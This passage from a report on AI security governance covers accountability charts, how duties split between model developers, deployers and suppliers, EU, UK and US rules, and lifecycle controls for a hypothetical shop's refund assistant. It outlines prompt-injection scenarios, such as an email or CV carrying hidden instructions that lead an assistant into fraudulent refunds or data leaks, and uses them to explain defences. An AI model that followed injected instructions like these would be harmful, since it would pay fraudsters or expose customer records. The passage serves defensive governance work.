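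The chief operating officer accepts the residual risk, rather than the head of customer service, who has already argued for the project. If the estimated risk is above the board's tolerance, the chief operating officer can't accept it and must either reduce the risk or ask the board to change the tolerance. A company could reasonably leave this decision with the business owner, who feels the losses first, if somebody else can refuse.

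The CISO is responsible for testing and decides what to attack, how long to spend and whether the results count as a pass. The machine learning team explains how the assistant works but doesn't choose the tests. Bad results go directly to the chief operating officer so that a project manager can't soften them.

Shutdown has to be quick, so the engineer on call can turn the assistant off without asking anyone. The CISO answers for whether the off switch works and whether engineers feel free to use it. If an engineer turns the assistant off over what proves to be a false alarm and the sales director complains, the CISO must defend the engineer. Turning the assistant back on means accepting the risk again, so the chief operating officer makes that decision.

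Many organisations seem not to have settled who answers for AI security. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could halt one within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

The table has no row for a committee, but the people in the "consulted" column can meet as one. A company with a chief AI officer could make that person accountable for approving uses, but should probably make someone else accountable for testing and residual risk. In a ten-person business, the owner may be accountable for every row. It is still worth paying an outsider to do the testing, because that is the easiest separation of duties for a small business to buy.

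The payment system should keep the refund function disconnected until the finance director has approved the connection. Otherwise the director is formally accountable but has no real control over it.

### Who owns it in practice

Surveys give very different answers, partly because their questions and respondents differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) draws on an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025. ISACA, a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published its report in 2025 but collected the answers, from more than 670 people in 45 countries, in spring 2024. Security Magazine reports a further survey by Acuvity, an AI security company.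 Schellman's article about its own survey gives no sample size.

| Survey | What the question was about | Most common answers | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Who leads the protection of AI systems | Security team 53% | Google paid for it and helped write the questions |
| Security Magazine, on Acuvity's survey | Who leads AI security | Chief information officer 29%, chief data officer 17%, infrastructure teams 15%, CISO 14.5% | Acuvity sells AI security products |
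| ISACA | Who has ultimate responsibility for AI | Board or executives 28%, don't know 20%, chief information or technology officer 18%, CISO 13% | ISACA sells professional certificates |
| The IAPP report | Which department has primary responsibility for AI governance | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17% | Credo AI, the co-publisher, sells AI governance software |
| Schellman | Who decides whether to buy and adopt AI | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% | Schellman sells AI assessments |

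Some of these results are compatible, because a security team can be responsible for most of the protection while the board or an executive is accountable for the outcome. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* adds, from the CSA survey, that decisions about deploying AI are spread across AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups, while protection falls mainly to security teams. Many security teams may therefore be protecting systems that others chose.

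The CSA and Acuvity results are harder to reconcile. Both concern who leads on security, but the share for the security side is 53% in the CSA's results and 14.5% in Acuvity's. Acuvity's options included individual executives as well as teams, and a security team may well work under a chief information officer, which could explain part of the gap. The CSA's respondents were also IT and security people answering about their own area. I would not trust either figure as an estimate for companies in general.

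The answer depends on who is asked. Turner (2026), in *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations*, reports on a survey of 650 CISOs for Splunk, a security software company owned by Cisco. Nearly all said they were now responsible for AI governance and risk management. In ISACA's broader poll, only 13% said the CISO was ultimately responsible. Both groups may be right about what they were asked, but if a CISO believes the job is theirs and colleagues believe it is the board's, the disagreement will surface during an incident.

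In the IAPP report, only 5% of respondents placed AI governance mainly with security. The report favours having privacy or ethics departments lead it, because 67% of respondents whose privacy department led the work felt confident of complying with the EU's AI Act, against 36% where IT led. Those figures measure confidence about complying with a law, which has little to do with the ability to stop a prompt injection. AdExchanger, a trade publication, gives the 67% as the share of companies where privacy has primary responsibility for AI governance, but this seems to be a misreading, since the report puts that share at 22%.

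HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products, found that 73% of organisations reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?*, from NHI Mgmt Group, gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders. "Conflict" could mean anything from a serious dispute to a minor disagreement over budgets, so the figure can't show how often such conflict leaves a system unprotected.

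## How is the duty divided between developers, deployers and suppliers, and what does the law require?

A shop that names an accountable person for every decision about its refund assistant still depends on other companies, where it can't appoint anyone. One company trained the model, another may have written the software around it, and a third may run the servers. The shop's finance director can refuse to connect the refund function, but can't make the model's developer fix a weakness or delay a new version.

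Cloud companies have long had to divide security duties with their customers. Under their "shared responsibility" model, the provider secures some parts of a system, the customer secures the others, and a published list shows which parts are whose. Microsoft extends this model to AI by dividing a system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that connects it to data and tools, and the way people use it. In general, whoever performs a task is responsible for its security.

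The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has five layers. Three are like Microsoft's, with sector regulation added to the usage layer, and two new ones cover information and the model's developer. The framework's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

### Three ways to get a model

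Who secures what depends mainly on how the company gets its model. It can host a model by running a copy of the weights on computers it owns or rents, call one through an interface by sending text to another company's servers and getting text back, or buy finished software with a model inside. The table draws on Microsoft's and CoSAI's allocations of responsibility and leaves out mixed cases, which are common.

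| Part of the system | Company hosts the model | Company calls a model through an interface | Company buys finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company, though another firm usually trained it | Model provider | Software vendor and its model supplier |
| Application, including the system prompt | The company | The company | Software vendor; the company chooses the settings |
| Data | The company | The company chooses what to send; the provider protects what it receives | The company chooses what the software may read; the vendor protects what it stores |
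| Permissions | The company | The company | The company, within the options that the vendor offers |

A shop that hosts the model itself has the most control and the most work. Under CoSAI's framework, it is responsible for everything it runs on the rented computers, including the safety of the model. That is a heavy duty for a shop that only downloaded the weights, because a backdoor in them is so hard to find. The shop can check the publisher's cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but not whether the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

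If the shop uses a model through a provider's interface, the provider secures the weights and the servers. The shop still writes the system prompt, connects the tools and builds the checks in the payment system, so it is responsible for keeping the refund function away from the model that reads email. But the provider decides when to replace the model with another version. CoSAI sees this causing problems in health care, where organisations without a clear assignment of duties can't tell who should validate a changed model.

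When a shop uses finished software, the vendor writes the system prompt, and the shop may never see it. But Microsoft assigns usage policies, review processes and access control to the customer in every arrangement. The shop still decides which mailbox the assistant reads and whether the assistant may pay refunds.

Microsoft recommends that companies start with finished software because it requires the least expertise. That is reasonable advice for a small shop, though Microsoft sells a lot of this software. But if the vendor hasn't built in a refund limit, the shop has to set one in its payment system or do without.

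### Where each party assumes the other has acted

CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and make it reveal personal details from a database. The model's developer is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to the attack and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating its customers from one another, which limits the damage. The application developer is accountable for the checks that should have stopped the chatbot from accessing the personal details. The company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could access and for having an incident plan.

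CoSAI expects that if responsibility is not allocated in this way, the developer will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame its customer, and the application team will blame the model.

The gap can arise long before the attack. Suppose the shop buys its assistant as finished software. The model's developer has publicly warned that the model may follow instructions in untrusted text, and that anyone who builds on it should limit its tools. The vendor read this and added a refund limit, but left it off by default because every customer needs a different figure. The shop's staff assume that a product sold for handling refunds comes with a safe limit. Although the developer and the vendor both took precautions, no limit is in force when the fraudulent email arrives, and the payment company pays because it sees a valid access key.

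Microsoft mentions that a provider may offer security controls as options for the customer to configure. These options are an obvious place for a gap in responsibility, because the vendor can truthfully tell an investigator that the control existed even if nobody configured it. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component helps only if the components are small enough. "The application" is too large, so the shop needs a separate line for the refund limit, showing who builds it, who sets it and who checks it after an update.

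CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule that each component should have a single owner. When a company builds on someone else's platform, CoSAI marks responsibility as "shared" for the documents that the software fetches for the model. Those documents are one of the main routes for indirect prompt injection, so they need a single owner more than most components do.

When people start every action an agent takes, CoSAI leaves the main accountability with the organisation that uses it. As the agent acts more freely, accountability for its behaviour moves to the application developer, and at the highest level of autonomy the supplier of the agent platform shares it. The deploying organisation is still accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the rules on when a person steps in. A shop's AI assistant that pays small refunds on its own and leaves only exceptions to staff is near the highest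 level. A similar difficulty arises here, because the supplier may well object that the shop chose to give the assistant so much freedom. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI advises organisations to get the supplier's accountability written into the contract.

Buyers can also ask for evidence. CoSAI's minimum list includes red-team results and training-data documents from a model's developer, and an independent audit report and incident response commitments from a cloud provider. For highly autonomous agents, it calls for a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment. A small shop probably can't negotiate terms with a large developer, but it can ask for this evidence before it buys and go elsewhere if the answers are poor.

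CoSAI leaves the question of who pays for the harm to law and contracts. In one of its examples, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's bereavement policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay $812.02. Although no attacker was involved in that case, the shop should also expect customers to bring their complaints to it, whoever built the assistant.

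### Who does what during an incident

Unclear duties matter most during an incident, when several companies may have to act within hours. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report (IR) 8621. In its summary, NIST lists clarifying "coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work, so it still has to work out the division of duties with these groups.

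NIST had held a panel on the question at the workshop, with speakers from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST itself. In an abstract for another session (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, wrote that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. He thinks each phase of the usual plan, from preparation to post-incident review, needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent.

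To trace a refund to the malicious email that caused it, an investigator may need the model provider's record of the prompt, the software vendor's record of the tool call and the shop's record of the payment. If the provider deletes its records after a week and the shop notices the loss after a month, nobody can reconstruct the attack. NIST lists evidence collection and information sharing as future work, along with new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

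NIST plans to start with two workstreams, one on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. A run of strange refunds could have either cause, so it would help if both sets of guidance listed the same people to contact first.

### The EU AI Act

Law can settle some of these questions by assigning duties in advance. The EU's AI Act does this mainly for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, which are listed in Annex III of the Act. Others are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The refund assistant is probably neither, but a system that ranked the shop's job applicants would be high-risk.

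Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If the shop built its own hiring tool on a rented model, it would be both.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, and the provider has to make sure that the system complies. The system must also withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must deal with data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an applicant's CV seems to fit "inputs designed to cause the AI model to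 make a mistake".

It is hard to know how much security is enough, because Article 15 gives no figure for what is "appropriate". "Resilient" can't sensibly mean immune, since no known defence stops every injection. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but this list doesn't name cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and developers can use an EU code of practice to show that they meet it.

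Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a system it bought. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If a manager has the shop's complaints assistant rank job applicants, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet Article 15's requirements, even though it has never seen the model's internals.

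The original provider normally has to help by supplying information and reasonable technical access. Steptoe, a law firm, notes an exception where the original provider expressly prohibited changing the system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore avoid having to help by including this prohibition in its terms, and a customer who changes the system anyway takes on the provider's duties without that help.

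Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a responsibility table. Volunteers who publish a free, open-source software library are exempt, but the exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose models.

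Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. A shop that buys hiring software, for example, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so a junior clerk who can't overrule the software doesn't qualify. If the shop controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose.

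If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For high-risk systems, the Act therefore provides part of the call list that NIST's workshop participants were looking for. Fines for breaking provider or deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

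None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk obligations because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives both new dates.

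If a supplier has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a reason to delay redesigning older systems, which is unfortunate because the most effective defences against prompt injection are design changes.

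The amendments also highlight a link with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital parts. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This fits the view that AI security is mostly ordinary cybersecurity. How well the arrangement works will depend on whether manufacturers include data poisoning and misleading inputs in their risk assessments or treat the model as just another software component.

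The amendments move AI in machinery largely under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products under Annex I, the Commission may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where existing product law protects people equally well.

### NIS2 and DORA

Two EU laws that contain little about AI already cover many of the organisations that use it. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. EU countries had to put it into national law by October 2024, and many were late. It usually doesn't cover an ordinary online shop, unless the shop also runs a marketplace for other sellers. NIS2 covers the network and information systems that an organisation uses for its work, so a hospital's AI assistant falls under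 the same rules as its email.

Article 20 requires management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. A hospital's board, for example, can delegate the work to a CISO but must approve the measures itself. Members of management bodies must also take cybersecurity training, and countries must make it possible to hold these bodies liable if the organisation breaks the rules on cybersecurity measures.

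This gives the organisational view of AI security limited legal force. The liability concerns breaches of Article 21, which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so one successful prompt injection doesn't by itself mean that the board has broken the law. A board could also approve a document it barely understands, but oversight is harder to fake, at least if a regulator asks what the board did after hearing that the assistant's refund function had no limit.

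Article 21 requires the organisation to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and the quality of its security practices. These suppliers would include the company behind a rented model. After a significant incident, Article 23 gives the organisation 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It can't easily meet those deadlines if the model provider takes a week to reply, so the contract should give the provider a shorter deadline.

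DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. For these firms, it replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting. Under Article 5, the management body is ultimately responsible for the firm's technology risk. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations.

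That removes one of the excuses in CoSAI's example. A bank whose chatbot leaks account details can't satisfy its regulator by blaming the model provider, though it may be able to recover money from that provider under their contract. Article 30 lists what such contracts must contain, including the supplier's help during an incident and, for important functions, rights to inspect and audit. European supervisors can also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical.

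### The United States

US guidance on AI security, like the UK's code of practice, is mostly voluntary. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten practices for AI incidents, from technical preparation to informing affected parties, the government and the public. Companies can choose whether to report an incident under this guidance, whereas NIS2 requires a report within 24 hours. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and add only that they "may also apply to deployers". They therefore give a shop that deploys AI little help in dividing duties with its suppliers.

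General laws still apply to American companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices under a statute that long predates language models. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. The FTC has long applied both tests to poor data security. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could use the unfairness test this way.

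The FTC has already used its powers on AI developers. In 2023 it opened an investigation of OpenAI, asking about the company's data security and false statements its chatbot had made about people. In September 2025, using a separate power to study an industry, it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor those chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.

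An inquiry of either kind doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and consumer law doesn't list duties for developers and deployers. But voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences, because a company that tells customers it follows a security practice, and doesn't, may be deceiving them. If the shop's website promised that customer records were safe while any stranger's email could make the assistant forward them, the FTC could act against the shop without first deciding how much the model developer was at fault.

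## What has to be done at each stage of the lifecycle?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be secure throughout their lifecycle, from design through development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Testing a system thoroughly once, just before release, and then leaving it alone would not be enough. The article doesn't specify what to do at each stage.

That might be enough if nothing changed afterwards. Suppose the refund assistant passes its tests in October. By January, a manager has told it in the system prompt to be generous about late Christmas presents, the web team has rewritten the returns policy it looks up, the provider has replaced the model, and engineers have added a tool. The shop can now infer very little from the October result about the system it is running.

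Threats to an AI system change even when the system stays the same. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives the hypothetical example of a company that has to build new filters for its chatbot because a prompt injection technique using emoticons has suddenly become popular with hackers. Existing problems can also go unnoticed for a while. Developers who train a model on poisoned public data will probably find out only after training, if at all.

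### The UK Code and the European standard

The guide accompanies the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in January 2025. DSIT developed the Code with the NCSC, building on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses to a 2024 consultation, with 80% of respondents in favour of the plan. That suggests the Code is acceptable to the organisations that would use it, but it isn't evidence that the Code prevents attacks. Respondents also wanted help applying the Code, so DSIT commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos.

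The government always meant the Code to become an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published a first version in April 2025 and a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. The standard repeats the Code's provisions almost word for word, and DSIT (2025) has promised to update the Code to match it.

Both documents have thirteen principles, which break down into 72 provisions:

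- **Design:** train staff, build for security as well as performance, manage threats, and keep people responsible for the system.
- **Development:** protect the system's assets, infrastructure and supply chain, document its data, models and prompts, and test it.
- **Deployment:** inform and support users.
- **Maintenance:** install updates and monitor behaviour.
- **End of life:** dispose of data and models safely.

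The Code is voluntary, so its requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw conflicting ones, which gives it more weight without making it law. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis, so a company shouldn't assume that meeting the standard satisfies Article 15. One provision recommends that organisations check whether their outside providers follow the standard, and a large customer could still make this a contractual requirement.

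The provisions apply mainly to three parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and most of the principles apply to them. System operators, roughly the deployers of earlier sections, put a system to use in their own infrastructure. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can be all three. A shop is both a developer and an operator if it writes its own system prompt and connects its own tools, but is usually just an operator if it buys finished software. In either case, the shop's head of data is a custodian because they decide who may use the customer records.

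Neither document assigns work to job titles, so the shop has to choose who signs off at each stage. The choices below follow the earlier responsibility chart for the refund assistant.

### Design

The shop first decides whether the job needs a language model and, if so, what the model may access. Sotiropoulos recommends considering a simpler algorithm if a chatbot only has to summarise text or judge its tone. The refund assistant has to interpret long, rambling complaints, so a language model is a reasonable choice.

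For permissions, Sotiropoulos suggests listing every planned connection and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. The specialist should also consider connections used in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. At the shop, the specialist might notice that an assistant with access to both the order database and outgoing mail could leak customer records, although each connection looks harmless alone. Engineers should also switch off features the assistant doesn't need, such as image input if it only reads text.

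The guide distinguishes between actions that a person can cancel afterwards and actions that a person must approve first. Booking an appointment or ordering office supplies can go in the first group. Making a personalised offer to a customer goes in the second, because a mistake could cause legal trouble and damage the company's reputation. Large refunds also go in the second, because money is hard to recover from a fraudster.

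This stage should produce a written assessment of the business need, a list of permissions and a threat model, which sets out how attackers might harm the system and what will stop them. Sotiropoulos wants each standard control in the design linked to a test case, so that testers know what to check. The head of customer service signs the assessment, and the finance director separately signs the permission to make refunds.

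A typical failure is to give the assistant an existing employee's account in the payment system because creating a restricted one takes longer. The assistant works, but it can do anything the employee could, including paying money into new accounts.

### Development

During development, the team decides which outside components and data to trust. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must record its reasons, assess the risk, add controls and tell its users. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a company adopts a fraud-detection model with no documentation because it raises fewer false alarms than the alternatives. The company scans the model for malicious code and tries it first on low-risk cases. The written justification is useful because it requires somebody to defend the choice before anything goes wrong.

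In another example, a chatbot team leaves its model provider because the provider won't accept contract terms that cover encryption and data retention and ban retraining with customers' data. Engineers can spot that problem, but changing supplier usually requires someone who controls the budget.

Much of the engineering at this stage is record-keeping. The guide recommends these measures for a chatbot:

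- Keep the system prompt under version control, so that the team can see who changed it and when.
- Send an alert when someone edits a prompt that contains safeguards.
- Log which documents the software retrieves, and keep dated copies of the smaller collections.
- Use invented data for development and testing.

The standard also recommends being able to restore a "known good state". The shop can back up its prompts, settings and retrieved documents, but not a model it rents. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the shop needs a substitute. The guide suggests a second provider, a model on the shop's own machines or, if neither is available, pre-written replies.

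Both documents list testing under development, though Sotiropoulos says it matters just as much for deployment. The guide's chatbot team tests for instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs and brings in outside testers. The shop should likewise test both the text of emails and their attachments.

The machine learning lead signs the inventory of components, and the CISO signs the test report. These two documents and the prompt history are the main evidence from this stage. Without the prompt history, a team investigating strange refunds might be unable to tell which prompt the assistant was using, because a colleague had edited it directly in the live system.

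### Deployment

The chief operating officer now decides whether to go live with the remaining risk. AI security involves more than this release check, although many people think of the check as the whole of it. The deployment chapter contains only five provisions, all about users, and does not cover the tests. Operators must explain to users how the system uses their data and where it is likely to fail, and must tell them about security updates. Developers and operators should also help users during an incident.

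One of the shop's main controls, staff approval of large refunds, depends on these provisions. If the assistant's summary includes a claim that management has already agreed, and nobody has warned staff that such a line may come from the customer's email, they will probably approve a fraudulent claim. Sotiropoulos also warns against designs that condition people to click an approve button. The shop's approval screen should show the original email and the order next to the assistant's summary.

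The evidence from the deployment stage consists of the instructions given to staff and customers, a tested incident plan, and the chief operating officer's signed entry in the risk register.

### Maintenance

After release, somebody has to keep checking that the assistant in use is still the one the shop approved. The CISO signs these reviews, and the chief operating officer must accept the risk again if it has grown.

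Sotiropoulos allows 48 hours to fix critical flaws in a chatbot's third-party components, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for the rest. When the team moves to a new major version of the model, it runs automated tests to check whether the safeguards still work. Probably the most common failure at this stage is that the shop's provider changes the model and nobody repeats the tests, so a defence that used to work may stop working without anyone noticing.

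Logs are the other main evidence, along with a record of changes and the results of repeated tests. To protect privacy, the guide advises companies to log details such as times and session numbers, and to avoid storing full messages unless they are anonymised or needed to solve a problem. But an investigator who suspects prompt injection needs the exact words. The shop can solve this by logging a reference to each email, as long as it keeps the email itself in the inbox.

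The standard requires operators to keep logs (*shall*) but only recommends that they analyse them (*should*), so a company could meet every requirement without anyone reading the logs. The shop would do better to set alerts, such as one for a sudden rise in cases that staff have to take over.

### End of life

When the shop retires the assistant, it decides what to delete, what to keep and which access to close. One provision on disposal covers closing a system down, and the other covers passing a model or its training data to another organisation, as might happen if the shop sold part of its business. Both require developers and operators to involve the data custodian, so the head of data should sign the deletion record.

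When a chatbot is retired, Sotiropoulos recommends deleting conversation logs, prompt data and configurations, and checking that any data used for fine-tuning through the provider's interface has also been deleted. But the guide's chatbot team keeps its log of chat details for a year. The shop needs to reconcile the two, because fraud may be discovered after the assistant is retired. It could keep the refund log for the full year and delete everything else immediately.

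A likely mistake is to switch off the assistant but leave its access key to the payment system working. An attacker who later finds the key can use the refund function without having to fool a model.

### Which provisions need engineers, and which need managers?

The 72 provisions give a rough test of whether AI security is mainly technical. In the table, "engineering" means a technical team could meet the provision within its normal powers. "Management" means the provision mainly needs someone to spend money, instruct staff, deal with suppliers or decide what to tell customers. "Both" means it needs technical work and a management decision. The numbering follows the Code, and the standard keeps the same order.

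| Stage | Engineering | Management | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (26) | 6: 2.2, 2.3, 3.1.2, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 | 10: 1.1, 1.1.1, 1.2, 1.2.1, 1.2.2, 2.1.1, 2.5.1, 2.7, 3.3, 4.5 | 10: 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 3.1, 3.1.1, 3.1.3, 3.2, 3.4, 4.1 |
| Development (31) | 20: 5.1, 5.2, 5.3.1, 5.4, 5.4.1, 5.4.2, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 7.1, 7.3, 8.1, 8.1.1, 8.1.2, 8.2, 8.2.1, 8.3, 9.2, 9.4, 9.4.1 | 4: 6.6, 7.2.2, 7.4, 9.3 | 7: 5.3, 6.4, 6.5, 7.2, 7.2.1, 9.1, 9.2.1 |
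| Deployment (5) | 0 | 2: 10.1, 10.2.2 | 3: 10.2, 10.2.1, 10.3 |
| Maintenance (8) | 5: 11.1, 12.1, 12.2, 12.3, 12.4 | 0 | 3: 11.1.1, 11.2, 11.3 |
| End of life (2) | 0 | 0 | 2: 13.1, 13.2 |
| **Total (72)** | **31** | **16** | **25** |

On this count, 56 provisions need engineering and 41 need management authority, including 25 that need both. The sorting involves judgement. For example, provision 5.1, the inventory of assets, counts as engineering, but a company whose departments buy their own AI tools would need a manager to make those departments report what they have. Moving five provisions from the other columns into engineering would reduce the share that needs management to half.

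The count also gives every provision equal weight, although some clearly matter more than others. Provision 2.6, on limiting permissions, probably matters more to the shop than 1.2.1, on sending security news through several channels. Five of the sixteen management provisions cover only staff training.

Nearly two-thirds of the engineering provisions fall under development, while most of the management provisions fall under design. A company that left everything to its engineers might build the assistant carefully and keep good records, but never properly decide whether it should be able to pay refunds.

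### What if the system changes every week?

A sequence of five stages suits a project that takes months to design and release, but many AI systems change much faster. If the shop's engineers had to collect a full set of signatures for every new line in the prompt, they would soon stop improving the assistant or start changing it without approval.

The guide recommends giving users at least a month's notice of a model update and at least a month to try it out. A developer that released a new version every week would always have four or five versions waiting. An update that fixed a serious weakness in the model would also have to wait, even though the guide calls for fixing critical flaws in a chatbot's components within 48 hours. The standard itself requires notice before an update but sets no minimum period, which seems wiser.

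ETSI accepts part of this objection. When it announced *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification for automated, ongoing checks, ETSI (2026) stated that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write the specification, says in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that the method turns legal and other requirements into measurable criteria. This should work well for some controls. Software can confirm every hour that the shop's refund limit is in place, but it can't tell whether the limit is sensible.

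A better reply is that the stages are types of work, and a change can send the team back to whichever type it affects. The standard already contains several triggers. A new or altered setting calls for fresh threat modelling, and a model revised in response to user feedback needs new checks on its data. Organisations must rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and developers should treat a major update as a new version. The shop could turn these into a short list:

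| Change | What the team repeats | Who signs again |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the system prompt | Automated attack tests | Nobody, if the tests pass |
| New version of the model | Full evaluation and attack tests | CISO |
| New source of data | Checks on the data and on who can alter it | Head of data |
| New tool or wider permission | Threat model, permission review and tests | The tool's owner, then the chief operating officer |
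| Newly reported type of attack | The affected part of the threat model, and its tests | CISO |

A strict reading of the trigger for altered settings could require new threat modelling for every edit to the prompt. The shop can keep this manageable by agreeing in advance which edits the existing threat model covers. Sotiropoulos recommends reusable evaluations and tests that run automatically whenever the software changes. A small edit might then need only a few minutes of computing, and managers would meet only for larger changes, such as a new tool.

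This approach fails if nobody notices the change, so the shop should ask its provider for advance notice and, where possible, for a fixed version of the model that stays available during testing. Small edits can also add up to a large change without any of them triggering a full review, and the provision on major updates is only a recommendation that doesn't define "major". A regular review can catch changes that were missed. The guide takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, and an assistant that pays out money should be reviewed towards the more frequent end of that range.

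Some agents keep notes from earlier cases and use them in later ones, so their behaviour can change without anyone editing the system, and no release triggers a review. The shop therefore has to rely more on monitoring these agents and on limits inside the payment system, which the agents' notes can't alter.

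## What does trustworthiness guidance add to security?

The UK Code covers only security, so a shop could follow every provision and still run a bad refund assistant. The assistant might resist attacks well but reject valid claims, or handle complaints in fluent English better than complaints from customers who are still learning the language. Other guidance covers the broader question of whether people have good reason to rely on an AI system, and includes security as one part of it.

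The main American example is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF). NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after several workshops and two drafts for public comment. The framework is voluntary, and organisations of any size or sector can use it.

### Four functions and a few provisions on security

The AI RMF sorts the work into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and assigns roles for everything it does with AI. Under "map", it works out what a particular system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and other ways of judging those risks, and "manage" covers what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with the system. The last three roughly match how the shop identified, assessed and treated the risk of injected refunds.

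The functions have 72 subcategories. Only one, MEASURE 2.7, mentions security by name, but several others affect it.

GOVERN 2 calls for organisations to document who does what in managing AI risk, and to train their staff and partners. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from developing and deploying AI. The shop's sales director made such a decision by refusing a cap on refunds, so an executive would have to take responsibility for it. But GOVERN 2.3 doesn't specify which executive, so a company could write that "leadership" is responsible and still have no specific person to ask when a refund goes wrong.

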